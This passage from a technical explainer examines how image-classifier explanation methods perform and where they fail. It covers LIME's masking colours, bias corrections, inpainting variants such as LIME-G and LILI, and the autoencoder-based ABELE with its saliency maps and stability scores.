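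For comparison, they also applied the mask inside the network with a method called layer masking. It passes the mask from layer to layer and pads the visible part with averages of its own border, so that no foreign colour enters. With this method, the area was 0.577 for squares and 0.551 for Quickshift. Black patches therefore still distort the results when LIME uses its default Quickshift regions, but much less than the experiments with squares suggest.

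The same study tested LIME with Quickshift regions on 512 photographs. It hid the 20 regions that LIME ranked highest and measured the network's accuracy, where lower is better. Accuracy was 0.570 when LIME had used black to replace removed regions, 0.348 with grey and 0.229 with layer masking. The test hid regions with grey, which favours grey over black, but layer masking did better than both.

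The outline of a patch can also reveal what it covers. A black patch with the exact shape of sunglasses still looks like sunglasses, so the network keeps the label and the hidden object seems unimportant. The patch's colour can mislead the network too. It often mistook a prairie grouse under a black mask for a black grouse. Training with grey patches made the network robust to grey, but it still relied on the outline for classes such as sunglasses.

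Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Activation-Deactivation*, looked for a masking colour that works everywhere and found none. They searched for the smallest set of pixels that preserves a label when the rest of the picture is masked. They tried four masking values on one photograph of an ibex with a newer network, EfficientNet-V2. Each time, the pixels that preserved the label "ibex" lay entirely outside the animal. Their method, like layer masking, switches off the affected activations inside the network. It requires access to the model's internals and so far works only for convolutional networks.

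Transformers are not immune either when the fill is black. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly labels "tumor". Blacking out irrelevant patches turned the label into "healthy", although the tumour remained in view. They measure the bias by comparing how often each label occurs on masked and on intact images:

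$$\text{bias} = \sum_k q_k \log \frac{q_k}{p_k},$$

where $p_k$ is the share of intact images with label $k$ and $q_k$ the share of masked ones. If a classifier calls half of the intact scans healthy but 90% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.37. The measure only registers shifts in the totals. Errors that cancel out, with as many scans wrongly moved to "healthy" as away from it, leave it at zero.

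Sridhar and colleagues treat the bias as a superficial fault in the network's outputs. They leave the network unchanged and fit a linear correction $Wz + b$ to its raw scores $z$, so that a masked image gets the same label as the intact one as far as possible. This often matched or beat retraining, although retraining did best on the brain scans. Since the correction uses only the scores, each corrected probability is best read as an estimate of how likely the intact image was to get that label.

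A milder correction comes from Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*. They divide the raw scores by a number that depends on how much of the picture is hidden, which makes the probabilities match the actual accuracy more closely. The order of the labels stays the same, so a half-masked dog labelled "crossword" is still a crossword, only with a different probability. They also prove a bound on how far poor calibration can distort a LIME-type explanation,

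$$\frac{1}{d}\|\phi - \phi^*\|^2 \le 2\,CE + \sqrt{8 \log(1/\delta)},$$

where $\phi$ is the actual explanation, $\phi^*$ the one for a perfectly calibrated model, $CE$ the largest calibration error and $\delta$ the chance that the bound fails. At 95% confidence the last term alone is 4.9. Weights between −1 and 1 can never differ by more than 4 on this scale, so the bound does not limit the distortion in practice.

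### Painting in something plausible

An inpainter is a network that fills a gap in a picture with content that fits the surroundings. It redraws only the masked area, unlike generators that alter the whole image. Agarwal and Nguyen built one called DeepFill into LIME and named the result LIME-G. If $\mathcal{I}$ is the inpainter, $x$ the original image and $M_i$ the mask made of all hidden regions, the classifier now scores

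$$x_i = \mathcal{I}(x, M_i).$$

The random choice of regions and the regression stay as they were.

The classifier gave more varied labels to LIME samples when the removed regions were inpainted rather than greyed out. It labelled 20.5% of 100,000 greyed-out samples as jigsaw puzzle, maze or hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom). With inpainting, the labels were spread almost evenly.

Agarwal and Nguyen tested how thoroughly each fill removes an object by applying it to the bird in 1,000 photographs. A classifier still named the right species in 26.4% of the blurred versions, 13.3% of the grey ones and 8.9% of the inpainted ones. They conclude that inpainting removes the telltale features more effectively. However, random noise lowered the classifier's accuracy to 4.4%, even though noise is not a natural replacement, so low accuracy can mean either that the bird is gone or that the fill has confused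 the classifier.

The explanations improved a little. On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, the deletion area fell from 0.136 to 0.117, and the error in locating the labelled object fell from 28.05% to 26.55%. Heatmaps from runs with different random samples also agreed more closely. With 50 superpixels and 500 samples, their rank correlation rose from 0.573 to 0.667, and with 150 superpixels from 0.155 to 0.379. Agarwal and Nguyen attribute this to the near-zero scores of many grey samples. When the score is close to zero whatever is hidden, the regression fits mostly noise.

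DeepFill fills the place of a small object convincingly because it can draw on the background around it. But when Agarwal and Nguyen used it to fill in the background around a bird, it added feathers and beaks. This weakness matters for LIME, which hides half of the regions on average, so the inpainter must often work from scattered pieces of the object.

### LILI and the band-aid

Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, replaced DeepFill with a newer inpainter, LaMa, in a method they call LILI (Leveraging Inpainting for Local Interpretability). Their motivating case is a photograph that the classifier labels "band-aid". They ran LIME on it with eight fixed replacements:

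- the mean colour of the superpixel (the default), of the whole image, or of the neighbouring superpixels;
- black;
- the median colour of the pixels at the image border, or of the superpixels there;
- the median of the neighbours' mean colours, or of all superpixels' mean colours.

None of the eight made the band-aid the most important region. Lindl and colleagues explain that such failures may occur because the replacement colour resembles the original or because the superpixel's shape reveals its content. The band-aid's superpixel, for example, is still strip-shaped when filled with one colour. LIME-G also missed the band-aid, while LILI ranked it first. The network's gradients also suggest that the band-aid influences the score, which gives LILI's result some independent support. However, this evidence comes from a single photograph, chosen because LIME fails on it.

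Superpixels rarely follow an object's edge exactly, and a better inpainter such as LaMa can rebuild the object from the sliver that remains. When Lindl and colleagues masked the fruit in a picture of three rose hips, LaMa painted it back in. They therefore widen the mask. Before sampling, LILI traces the outline of every superpixel and adds all pixels within a square of $m$ pixels around each point of that outline. The mask for a sample is the union of the widened masks of its hidden regions. With the wider mask, LaMa replaced the rose hips with background, and the classifier's confidence dropped.

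Widening a hidden region by $m$ pixels also hides pixels in neighbours that are supposed to stay visible. If a visible region of 30 by 30 pixels has hidden neighbours on all four sides, it keeps 24 by 24 of its own pixels (64%) when $m$ is 3, and only 14 by 14 (22%) when $m$ is 8. The regression still treats the region as fully present.

### Realism, accuracy and stability

Lindl and colleagues compared the three methods on ImageNet photographs with the InceptionV3 network.

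| | LIME | LIME-G | LILI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from real images (FID) | 30.5 | 56.5 | 6.7 |
| Mean saliency score, mask not widened | −1.625 | −1.637 | −1.766 |
| Mean saliency score, best widening | – | −1.744 (8 pixels) | −1.816 (3 pixels) |
| Agreement between runs (5 pixels for LIME-G and LILI) | 0.889 | 0.723 | 0.852 |
| Seconds per explanation | 4.4 | about 9 | about 12 |

FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares two sets of images by their activations in a late layer of InceptionV3. If $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of these activations for real images, and $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$ those for the samples, then

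$$\text{FID} = \|\mu - \mu_g\|^2 + \operatorname{tr}\left(\Sigma + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

A lower FID means more realistic samples. Lindl and colleagues used 10,000 photographs and five samples made from each. InceptionV3 is also the classifier they explain, so the low value for LILI means that its samples produce activations much like those of real photographs, as a replacement's should. But FID doesn't measure whether anything has been removed. An inpainter that restored every hidden object perfectly would get an FID of zero, because its samples would be the original photographs.

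The saliency score tests whether the highlighted area is enough for the label. One crops the picture to the smallest rectangle that contains the highest weights, enlarges the crop and lets the classifier score it. If the crop takes up a share $a$ of the picture and gets probability $p$, the score is

$$\log \max(a, 0.05) - \log p.$$

Small crops with high probabilities give low scores, and lower is better. The gap between −1.816 and −1.625 is about the difference between a crop covering 10% of the picture and one covering 12%, both with a probability of 0.6. The gain is modest, was measured on 100 photographs, and depends on the widening. At 8 pixels LILI scored −1.692, slightly worse than LIME-G at the same setting. The 3-pixel setting was the best of four tried on the same photographs, which biases its score somewhat in its favor.

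To measure stability, they explained each of 100 photographs ten times with the same superpixels and compared the rankings of the ten most important superpixels. They measured agreement with Kendall's $W$, which is 1 for identical rankings. With ten runs, the average rank correlation between two runs is $(10W - 1)/9$, which gives 0.88 for LIME, 0.84 for LILI and 0.69 for LIME-G.

Lindl and colleagues offer two hypotheses for why inpainting made the rankings less stable. LIME gives a hidden region the same colour in every sample, whereas an inpainter fills it differently depending on which other regions are hidden. Widened masks also overlap, so hiding one region damages its neighbours. Rerunning LILI's stability test without widening the masks would show how much the overlap contributes.

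The first reason is easy to demonstrate on a classifier that computes a weighted sum of pixels. With a fixed replacement, LIME's surrogate fits such a classifier exactly. With an inpainter, the value painted into a hidden pixel depends on the whole vector $z$:

$$f(x_i) = \sum_j \sum_{u \in J_j} \lambda_u \left[z_j x_u + (1 - z_j)\,\bar{x}_u(z)\right].$$

When an inpainter fills in the removed regions, it adds its own interactions between regions to the classifier's score. The linear surrogate cannot fit these interactions, and the resulting error appears as noise in its weights.

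These results seem to contradict Agarwal and Nguyen, who found LIME-G more stable than LIME, but the two comparisons used different versions of LIME. Agarwal and Nguyen filled the hidden regions with uniform grey, while Lindl and colleagues used each region's mean colour, which leaves the picture far more recognisable. Lindl and colleagues' LIME-G samples were also less realistic than their LIME samples, and the two studies differed in the number of samples and the agreement measure. Inpainting may well give more stable explanations than a poor fixed colour, but not than a better one.

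### What the weight compares now

At large bandwidth, a region's weight under LILI is the average score when the region is visible minus the average score when LaMa has painted over it. With realistic samples, this difference is less likely to reflect the classifier's reaction to grey patches. This is especially useful for networks that classify grey patches as crossword puzzles.

The explanation still consists of one number per region, however, and the limits of such a number remain. An inpainter asked to fill a gap in a sepia photograph will presumably paint in sepia, so the weights still cannot show that the tone decided the label "retro". Nor does inpainting prevent the weights of a large object from shrinking. Suppose an object covers $p$ regions, the classifier needs to see all of it, and the inpainter can restore it from any one visible piece. The score is then 1 unless all $p$ regions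 are hidden, and each region gets

$$\beta_j = 1 - \left(1 - 2^{-(p-1)}\right) = 2^{1-p}.$$

Black patches give the same weight, although the score is then 1 only if all $p$ regions are visible. The user therefore sees the same explanation even though the classifier scores the two sets of masked images in opposite ways.

The weight also depends on how well the inpainter can predict the removed region. Balasubramanian and Feizi note that an inpainter may redraw a dog's snout if a snout is the most likely content there. The snout then gets a weight near zero even if the classifier relies on it, just as a black region does under black replacement. A user can see when a fixed colour has left a region unchanged, but would have to look through the inpainter's samples to see whether it redrew what was removed.

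More powerful inpainters can also add objects. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) describes a test in which a diffusion model, a type of image generator, repaints the removed area to show the classifier's second-choice label. The test repaints at most half of the picture, because beyond that the model often just adds another object. LaMa isn't given a label to show, so the problem may be milder for LILI, but roughly half of LIME's samples hide more than half of the regions. If an added object changes the score in those samples, the regression attributes the change to the hidden regions.

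## How does an autoencoder explain a classification by changing the image?

ABELE (Adversarial Black box Explainer generating Latent Exemplars), Guidotti and colleagues' method, redraws the whole image, while an inpainter redraws only the hidden regions. It decodes altered latent codes into new images and fits a decision tree to the codes, whereas LIME fits a linear model to on/off vectors. The user sees the new images and a saliency map, but not the codes or the tree.

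### The adversarial autoencoder

An ordinary autoencoder only learns to copy. With encoder $E$ and decoder $G$, training lowers the reconstruction loss, for example the average over all training images $x$ of

$$\|x - G(E(x))\|^2.$$

This loss does not restrict where the codes lie. The encoder may put the nines at one end of the latent space and the fours at the other, with nothing in between. It may also give very different codes to similar images, which *Adversarial Autoencoders* (Makhzani, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2015) describes as a well-known fault. The decoder is not trained on codes in the gaps, so decoding one may produce a smudge.

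Makhzani and colleagues therefore also control how the codes are distributed. They choose a target distribution, called the prior, such as a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for each number. A third network, the discriminator $D$, takes a code and estimates the probability that it is a random draw from the prior and not the code of an image. Training has two phases, which alternate on every batch of images. In the reconstruction phase, the encoder and decoder learn to copy the batch. In the regularization phase, the discriminator learns to tell random draws from image codes, and the encoder then learns to produce codes that the discriminator cannot tell apart from the draws:

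$$\min_E \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{prior}}[\log D(z)] + \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log(1 - D(E(x)))].$$

If this works, the codes of real images fill the prior. A random draw then lands close to codes the decoder was trained on, so it decodes to something that resembles a training image. Makhzani and colleagues compressed MNIST digits to two numbers each and found that the codes covered the target distribution without holes. They took the sharp borders between the areas of different digits as a sign that images decoded between two codes still look like digits. A variational autoencoder, which matches the codes to the prior with a penalty term instead of a discriminator, left several small areas empty.

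Guidotti and colleagues trained a separate adversarial autoencoder for each of three datasets, using 8,000 images that the classifier had not been trained on. This training does not use the classifier. Each code has 4 numbers for MNIST, 8 for Fashion-MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, whose images each have 3,072 pixel values.

### From an image to a rule

To explain one image, ABELE goes through eight steps:

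1. The encoder turns the image into its code $z$.
2. A genetic search generates neighbours of $z$, some of which decode to images with the same label and some to images with a different one.
3. ABELE discards neighbours that the discriminator scores below 0.5.
4. The decoder draws the remaining neighbours, and the classifier labels the drawings.
5. ABELE fits a decision tree that predicts these labels from the codes.
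6. The path of $z$ through the tree gives a rule, and the nearest paths to other labels give counter-rules.
7. ABELE generates random codes, keeps those that satisfy the rule or a counter-rule and pass the discriminator, and decodes them into exemplars and counter-exemplars.
8. It compares the original image with the exemplars, pixel by pixel, to get the saliency map.

The search comes from LORE, a method for tabular data such as loan applications, which Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, proposed. It starts with many identical copies of $z$. In each generation it keeps the fittest codes, swaps two numbers between some pairs of codes and replaces some numbers with random values. Let $b$ be the classifier's label, $d$ a distance between 0 and 1, and let square brackets equal 1 when the statement inside is true and 0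 otherwise. For neighbours with a different label, the fitness of a code $h$ is

$$F_{\neq}(h) = [b(G(h)) \neq b(x)] + 1 - d(z, h) - [h = z].$$

A code at distance 0.1 has a fitness of 1.9 if its decoded image gets a different label from $x$ and 0.9 if it gets the same label. A second run uses $b(G(h)) = b(x)$ in the first bracket to collect neighbours with the same label as $x$.

LIME draws its masks without regard to the classifier, so a sample may contain few or no images with another label. ABELE searches for such images, but it must query the classifier for every latent code it evaluates. LORE uses 1,000 neighbours and ten generations, or around 10,000 queries, which is ten times LIME's default. The ABELE paper does not repeat these settings, but its published code, *Adversarial Black box Explainer generating Latent Exemplars*, requires the same genetic-search library as LORE.

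Guidotti and colleagues present the discriminator as a filter that separates real from fake exemplars, but its training suits it poorly for this job. If $p$ is the density of the prior and $q$ the density of real images' codes, the best possible discriminator outputs

$$D^*(h) = \frac{p(h)}{p(h) + q(h)}.$$

For a perfectly trained autoencoder, $p$ and $q$ are equal and the output is 0.5 everywhere, which is the threshold. In a hole, where the prior allows codes but no real image is encoded, $q$ is zero and the output is 1. An ideal discriminator would therefore pass the codes on which the decoder was trained least. Real discriminators are not ideal and may still remove some bad codes. But they score only the code, and no step in ABELE checks whether the decoded image looks real.

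Each node of the decision tree compares one latent number with a threshold. The rule is the set of conditions on the path $z$ takes from the root to a leaf. A counter-rule is the set of conditions on a path to a different label, and ABELE keeps the counter-rules for which $z$ fails the fewest conditions.

In an example from LORE, a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 is refused a loan under the rule "age at most 25, clerk, income at most 900". One path to "grant" requires only an income above 900, and another requires only a different job, so both become counter-rules. Two other paths also require an age above 25, and LORE drops them because each has two unmet conditions. Counting unmet conditions ignores the size of the changes, so a path that requires one latent number to move by 3 would be preferred to a path that requires two numbers to move by 0.1 each.

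### Exemplars and counter-exemplars

A rule restricts only the numbers in its conditions. *Exemplars and Counterexemplars Explanations for Image Classifiers, Targeting Skin Lesion Labeling* (Metta, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) applies ABELE to photographs of skin lesions, each encoded as 256 numbers. One rule for "mole" has six conditions, the first two being that number 7 is above −1.01 and number 99 is at most 0.07. The other 250 numbers can take any value, so an exemplar that satisfies the rule can look quite different from the original unless the random codes were drawn close to $z$.

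The tree can also be wrong about a code it was not fitted to. ABELE, as originally described, does not run the finished exemplars through the classifier to check them. *Explainable AI in Time-Sensitive Scenarios* (Russo, Metta and colleagues, 2025) adds this check in POEM, a faster successor that computes trees in advance and reuses one from a nearby image. POEM keeps an exemplar only if the classifier gives it the same label as the original image.

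POEM also builds counter-exemplars in a more controlled way, by starting from $z$ and moving only the numbers that violate the counter-rule to slightly past their thresholds. In one example from the paper, the code is (0.8, −0.34, 0.58, −0.13), and the only unmet condition is that the third number be at least 0.60. With a step of 0.04, the first candidate changes only the third number, to 0.64. If the discriminator rejects this candidate or the classifier's label stays the same, POEM tries 0.68, 0.72 and so on, up to a set number of attempts.

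For exemplars, by contrast, POEM draws the free numbers from the whole prior and shows the candidates farthest from the original, because Russo and colleagues want the user to see marked differences within a class. The classifier's label for such an image is correct, but a tree fitted to the neighbourhood of $z$ may be of little use for explaining images so far away. A user who sees a nine in very different handwriting learns that the classifier accepts it as a nine, but not why it accepted the original.

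The choice of counter-exemplar also affects what the user can conclude. Metta, Beretta and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Dermatological Diagnostics*, look for counter-exemplars that are close to the original in latent space and score high for the other label. These aims conflict, since the nearest image with another label usually lies just past the decision boundary, where the classifier is least certain. The user can learn from a near counter-exemplar how small a change is enough to switch the label, and from a high-scoring one what a typical member of the other class looks like.

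### The saliency map

ABELE gives pixel $u$ the median difference between the original and the exemplars $\tilde{h}$:

$$s_u = \operatorname{median}_{\tilde{h}}\left(x_u - \tilde{h}_u\right).$$

Positive values (blue) mark ink that the original has and the exemplars typically lack. Negative values (red) mark ink that only the exemplars have, and values near zero (yellow) mark what the original and the exemplars share. Guidotti and colleagues conclude from the blue and red areas that a nine may have a more compact loop, a zero may lean further and a boot may have a higher neck. They read the yellow areas as parts that must stay unchanged for the label to hold, such as the leg of the nine, the crossed lines of the four and the gap between trouser legs.

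The formula does not support the word "must". Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.9 in the original and 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 in three exemplars. The differences are 0, 0.1 and 0.8, and the median is 0.1, so the pixel looks nearly yellow. Yet the third exemplar has almost no ink there and is still a nine. Even if all three had kept the ink, that would only show that removing it was never tested. An empty corner is also yellow, because the decoder never draws anything there.

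Guidotti and colleagues also say that the map marks areas that push the image towards another label, and repeat this in a shorter paper, *Explaining Image Classifiers Generating Exemplars and Counter-Exemplars from Latent Representations* (2020). But the formula uses only exemplars, all of which are supposed to have the original label. A map of the areas that push the image towards "four" would need the counter-exemplars. The original is also a real image, while the exemplars come from the decoder, so wherever the autoencoder reproduces the image inaccurately, the map shows a difference unrelated to the classifier.

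### A path with two latent numbers

Suppose a digit has the code (0.2, 1.0) and the classifier labels it "nine". ABELE's tree has a single split, which gives the rule "first number at most 0.5" for "nine" and the counter-rule "first number above 0.5" for "four". ABELE picks the counter-exemplar (0.8, 1.0), and five equally spaced codes lead from the digit's code to this one. The last column gives the labels of an imagined classifier that switches to "four" when the first number passes 0.68.

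| Share of the way | Code | Tree | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.20, 1.0) | nine | nine |
| 1/4 | (0.35, 1.0) | nine | nine |
| 1/2 | (0.50, 1.0) | nine | nine |
| 3/4 | (0.65, 1.0) | four | nine |
| 1 | (0.80, 1.0) | four | four |

The tree changes its answer between the third and fourth drawings, and the classifier between the fourth and fifth. The tree can make such an error even if it labels every neighbour correctly. The search favours codes close to $z$ for "nine" and codes just past the border for "four". If the nines it found have first numbers up to 0.3 and the fours start at 0.7, any threshold in between gives the tree an accuracy of 1 on the neighbours. A tree that splits halfway puts the threshold at 0.5, so the threshold depends on where the search happened to leave a gap.

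One therefore has to decode every point on the path and classify the resulting image. This can also reveal a detour that the tree leaves out, such as a stretch of images classified as sevens between the nines and the fours. The first decoded image needs classifying too, because it is the autoencoder's copy of the original and may get a different label.

Once two neighbouring drawings have different labels, a few more queries locate the change precisely. Here it lies between 0.65 and 0.80. Each test at the midpoint halves the interval, so after five tests it is less than 0.005 wide. The tree is needed only to find a promising destination, because the labels along the path come directly from the classifier.

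### Nines into fours and boots into sneakers

Guidotti and colleagues show three exemplars and two counter-exemplars for each digit or garment they explained. The exemplars include the nines that almost look like fours. One counter-exemplar of the nine has a hole in the upper part of its loop and is labeled "four". Another is too thin in the lower part of the loop and is labeled "seven". A boot with a poorly defined neck is labeled "sneaker".

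The interpolations between an original image and a counter-exemplar used only codes that satisfy the rule or the counter-rule. In the resulting series, the nine's loop opens and the boot loses its neck.

The classifier assigned the labels to these drawings, but "because the loop opened" is a human interpretation of them. When a latent number changes, the decoder redraws the entire digit, so the slant, stroke thickness and leg length may change along with the loop. To test the interpretation, one could take the last drawing labelled "nine", erase only the pixels at the top of the loop and query the classifier again. Guidotti and colleagues do not report such a test. Their pictures come from a three-layer network and two sets of small greyscale images. They left out the pictures for CIFAR-10's colour photographs for lack of space.

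### What a changing image can express

Unlike a region weight, a series of decoded images can show which direction of change affects the label. LIME with black replacement cannot test the effect of filling the gap at the top of a four, but a decoder can draw a thin line across it. If the label then changes to "nine", the user learns that adding ink there affects the classification. A decoder can also change many regions at once, for example by slanting a digit or thickening all its strokes, which no choice of superpixels would capture.

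The series also shows how much the image has to change before the classification does. For one way of opening a nine's loop, the change in classification falls between two adjacent drawings, the last "nine" and the first "four". A weight of 0.5 on the top of the loop does not show whether the classifier tolerates a wide opening or none. The user has to judge the size of the change from the pictures, since a step of 0.15 in the latent space may barely change the drawing in one part of the space and turn it into a different digit in another.

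Finally, a series of decoded images can show where the label changes and how the score changes before that point. For example, a series in which a region gradually brightens would distinguish the three imaginary classifiers that had the same LIME weight but responded differently to brightening. This works only if the decoder can vary the brightness. The user must also see each image's score as well as its label, because the label would stay the same while the score fell steadily from 0.99 to 0.51.

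All of these statements concern one path through the latent space. They do not add up to a total over regions, so a user cannot learn from them what share of the score comes from the background.

### What the latent numbers leave out

ABELE's rules are precise, but people can't interpret them. Under the counter-rule for the mole, if number 7 is at most −1.01, the tree predicts basal cell carcinoma, a form of skin cancer. Metta and colleagues say that this representation gives humans no accessible information and is meant for internal use. People therefore have to work out what number 7 does from the drawings, and a few examples can suggest several meanings.

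The reconstruction and regularization losses do not favor latent numbers that correspond to nameable properties such as slant or thickness. A normal distribution with the same spread in every direction is unchanged by rotation, so one could rotate all the codes by 45 degrees and have the decoder first rotate them back, without changing the drawings or either loss. Every latent number would then be a mixture of the old ones.

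The tree, however, is sensitive to such a rotation because each of its conditions involves a single number. In the two-number example, the border between nine and four was a vertical line at 0.5. After the rotation it runs diagonally, along

$$\frac{u_1 + u_2}{\sqrt{2}} = 0.5,$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the new numbers. A tree can only approximate this line with a staircase of horizontal and vertical steps. It needs more splits, and it may produce one counter-rule that raises $u_1$ and another that raises $u_2$. The classifier and the image have not changed, but the rules and counter-exemplars have.

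The straight line between two latent codes is also only one of many possible paths. A curved path, or a line to another counter-exemplar, may pass through different digits and cross the decision boundary elsewhere. Later methods use curved paths and other generators. The label might change when the digit's loop opens on one path, and when its leg gets shorter on another. A single series of images therefore shows one way that is enough to change the label, but not whether there are easier ones.

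The explanation can contain only images that the decoder can draw. A code of 4, 8 or 16 numbers per image loses much of the detail. Metta and colleagues used 256 numbers for skin lesions because smaller codes gave blurred and monotonous images. Standard training failed on these photographs because the decoder kept producing nearly the same few lesions, a fault known as mode collapse. They had to start training at 7 by 7 pixels and repeatedly double the image size up to 224 by 224. If a classifier relies on a detail too small for the autoencoder to copy, such as the identification codes on scanned documents, no exemplar or counter-exemplar will show it.

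A good decoder has the opposite problem, because it has difficulty separating features that always occur together. An autoencoder trained on the wolf and husky photographs of Ribeiro and colleagues would learn to draw wolves with snow and huskies without it. The snow would disappear as the wolf turned into a husky, and the label would change somewhere in the middle. A viewer could easily attribute that change to the animal's face, although the classifier responded only to the snow. Masking the snow with grey patches produces far less realistic pictures, but it changes the background without changing the animal.

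## Is the autoencoder method more faithful and more stable than LIME?

In experiments presented in 2019, Guidotti and colleagues concluded that ABELE was more faithful and more stable than LIME. They trained a random forest and a neural network on each of three datasets. The networks correctly classified 99.2% of the MNIST digits, 92.1% of the Fashion-MNIST garments and 92.2% of the CIFAR-10 photographs, while the forests correctly classified 96.9%, 86.5% and 46.1%. They generated explanations for the 2,000 test images per dataset that they had kept out of the autoencoder's training.

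For the networks, they also ran five methods from a deep learning package: plain gradients, gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion, and ε-LRP, which passes the score back through the network layer by layer.

### Agreement between surrogate and classifier

Fidelity in these experiments is how accurately the surrogate predicts the classifier's labels for the neighbours. For the forests, ABELE's decision tree scored higher than LIME's linear model on all three datasets, but for the networks LIME scored slightly higher. ABELE's scores varied much less from image to image and had no outliers. Guidotti and colleagues report that the results are statistically significant and conclude that ABELE's surrogate is more faithful, but that conclusion holds only for the forests.

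The two scores are also hard to compare because LIME's surrogate was scored on masked copies of the image, while ABELE's was scored on images produced by its decoder. A score of 0.92 is hardly better than always guessing the original label if 90% of LIME's neighbours keep that label, but it would be impressive if half of ABELE's neighbours have other labels.

Other features of the test favour ABELE. ABELE's search can leave a gap at the border, which makes the neighbours easy for a tree to separate. Under Guidotti and colleagues' definition, the tree is also scored on the same neighbours it was fitted to. A tree allowed to grow deep enough can label all its training examples correctly, while a linear model with one coefficient per region usually cannot. Scoring on neighbours that were not used for fitting would have made the test fairer.

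Testing both methods on the same images is difficult. LIME's surrogate takes an on/off vector as its input, and a digit redrawn with a different slant has no such vector. One could encode a masked image and give its code to the autoencoder method's tree, but the code's four numbers would preserve little of the mask.

### Masking by saliency, and exemplars as a training set

In a second test, Guidotti and colleagues used the saliency maps to paint over all pixels whose value lay below a chosen percentile, then measured how often the network kept its label, a share they call relevance. ABELE did best on CIFAR-10 with black, grey and white paint. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST it was among the best with grey and white. With black paint it was level with the other methods on Fashion-MNIST. Guidotti and colleagues describe the black result on MNIST as "not good for mnist" in the full paper, but as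 in line with the competitors in their shorter paper.

Guidotti and colleagues read values near zero as parts that must stay and large positive values as ink that can change. But the test paints over the negative values first, then the values near zero, and the large positive values last. If their reading is right, the test removes the essential parts before the dispensable ones, and a good map should do badly. ABELE's success with grey and white paint is therefore evidence against their reading, unless the test measures something else.

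The colour matters because black paint changes only a digit's strokes and white paint changes only its background. This may be why ABELE performs worst on MNIST with black paint, which erases the strokes that the original image and the exemplars share.

The same percentile also removes different numbers of pixels from different maps. Gradient × input gives every black pixel a value of exactly zero. If 10% of a digit's pixels have negative values, 80% are zero and 10% are positive, then any threshold between the 10th and the 90th percentile paints over the same 10%. A map without ties would lose half its pixels at the 50th percentile.

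Guidotti and colleagues tested the exemplars with a nearest-neighbour classifier instead of human participants. The classifier gives a new image the label of the most similar image in a small collection. They filled the collection either with ABELE's exemplars and counter-exemplars for the network or with images that two prototype selectors had picked from the dataset. ABELE's images gave the highest accuracy when the collection was very small, with $n$ between one and four. One of the selectors, MMD, did better with larger collections, and the accuracies were comparable overall.

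High accuracy here means that the images are typical of their true labels, not that they explain the classifier. The CIFAR-10 forest is wrong more than half of the time, so faithful exemplars for it would often carry wrong labels and therefore make a poor training set.

### What the autoencoder fails to copy

ABELE can only be as faithful as its autoencoder's images allow. Guidotti and colleagues report the autoencoders' root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between an image and its copy. They do not state the pixel scale, but they used 0, 127 and 255 for black, grey and white, and errors above 1 would be impossible on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column therefore divides the error on new images by 255.

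| | RMSE, training images | RMSE, new images | Share of the brightness range |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 39.80 | 43.64 | 17% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 27.41 | 30.15 | 12% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20.26 | 45.12 | 18% |

An RMSE of 43.64 on a 784-pixel digit gives the same total squared error as turning 23 pixels from black to white. On CIFAR-10, the error on new images is more than twice that on training images, so the autoencoder has partly memorised its 8,000 training photographs. The higher error applies to the explained images because they are new.

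This error goes straight into the saliency map. Let $\hat{x} = G(E(x))$ be the autoencoder's copy of the image $x$, and $\tilde{h}$ an exemplar. Since $x_u - \tilde{h}_u = (x_u - \hat{x}_u) + (\hat{x}_u - \tilde{h}_u)$ and the first bracket is the same for every exemplar, it can move outside the median:

$$s_u = \underbrace{x_u - \hat{x}_u}_{\text{reconstruction error}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{median}_{\tilde{h}}\left(\hat{x}_u - \tilde{h}_u\right)}_{\text{difference from the exemplars}}.$$

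Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 200 in the original image and 140 in the autoencoder's copy, and three exemplars have values of 150, 140 and 120 there. The original differs from the exemplars by 50, 60 and 80, so the map shows the median, 60. The copy differs from them by −10, 0 and 20, with a median of 0. The whole value of 60 is therefore reconstruction error, but a user would read it as ink that the digit could lose without changing its label.

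The first term does not involve the classifier. Guidotti and colleagues do not report how large it is compared with the second, but one could find out by computing the map from $\hat{x}$ instead of $x$. That map would contain only the second term, but it would explain the copy rather than the original.

The interpolations also start from $\hat{x}$, whose label needs checking, and Guidotti and colleagues do not report how often the copies keep their labels.

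### The stability scores

Guidotti and colleagues measured stability with Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's local Lipschitz estimate, which is the largest change in the map relative to the change in the image. They compared each image with copies with added salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. The table gives the average scores for the networks, and lower scores mean more stable maps.

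| | ABELE | LIME | Plain gradients | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.380 | 1.485 | 0.393 | 0.729 | 0.776 | 0.726 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.455 | 1.616 | 0.415 | 0.490 | 0.554 | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.575 | 1.898 | 0.468 | 0.518 | 0.561 | 0.957 |

ε-LRP has the same scores as gradient × input. LIME is the least stable method on every dataset. ABELE's lead over plain gradients on MNIST is smaller than the standard deviation of either score, and on the other two datasets plain gradients do better. On CIFAR-10, ABELE comes fifth of seven. In their text, Guidotti and colleagues name gradient × input and integrated gradients as the best performers, which does not match these figures, and the table in their shorter paper leaves out plain gradients. On the forests, ABELE scored between 0.371 and 0.520, and LIME about 1.46.

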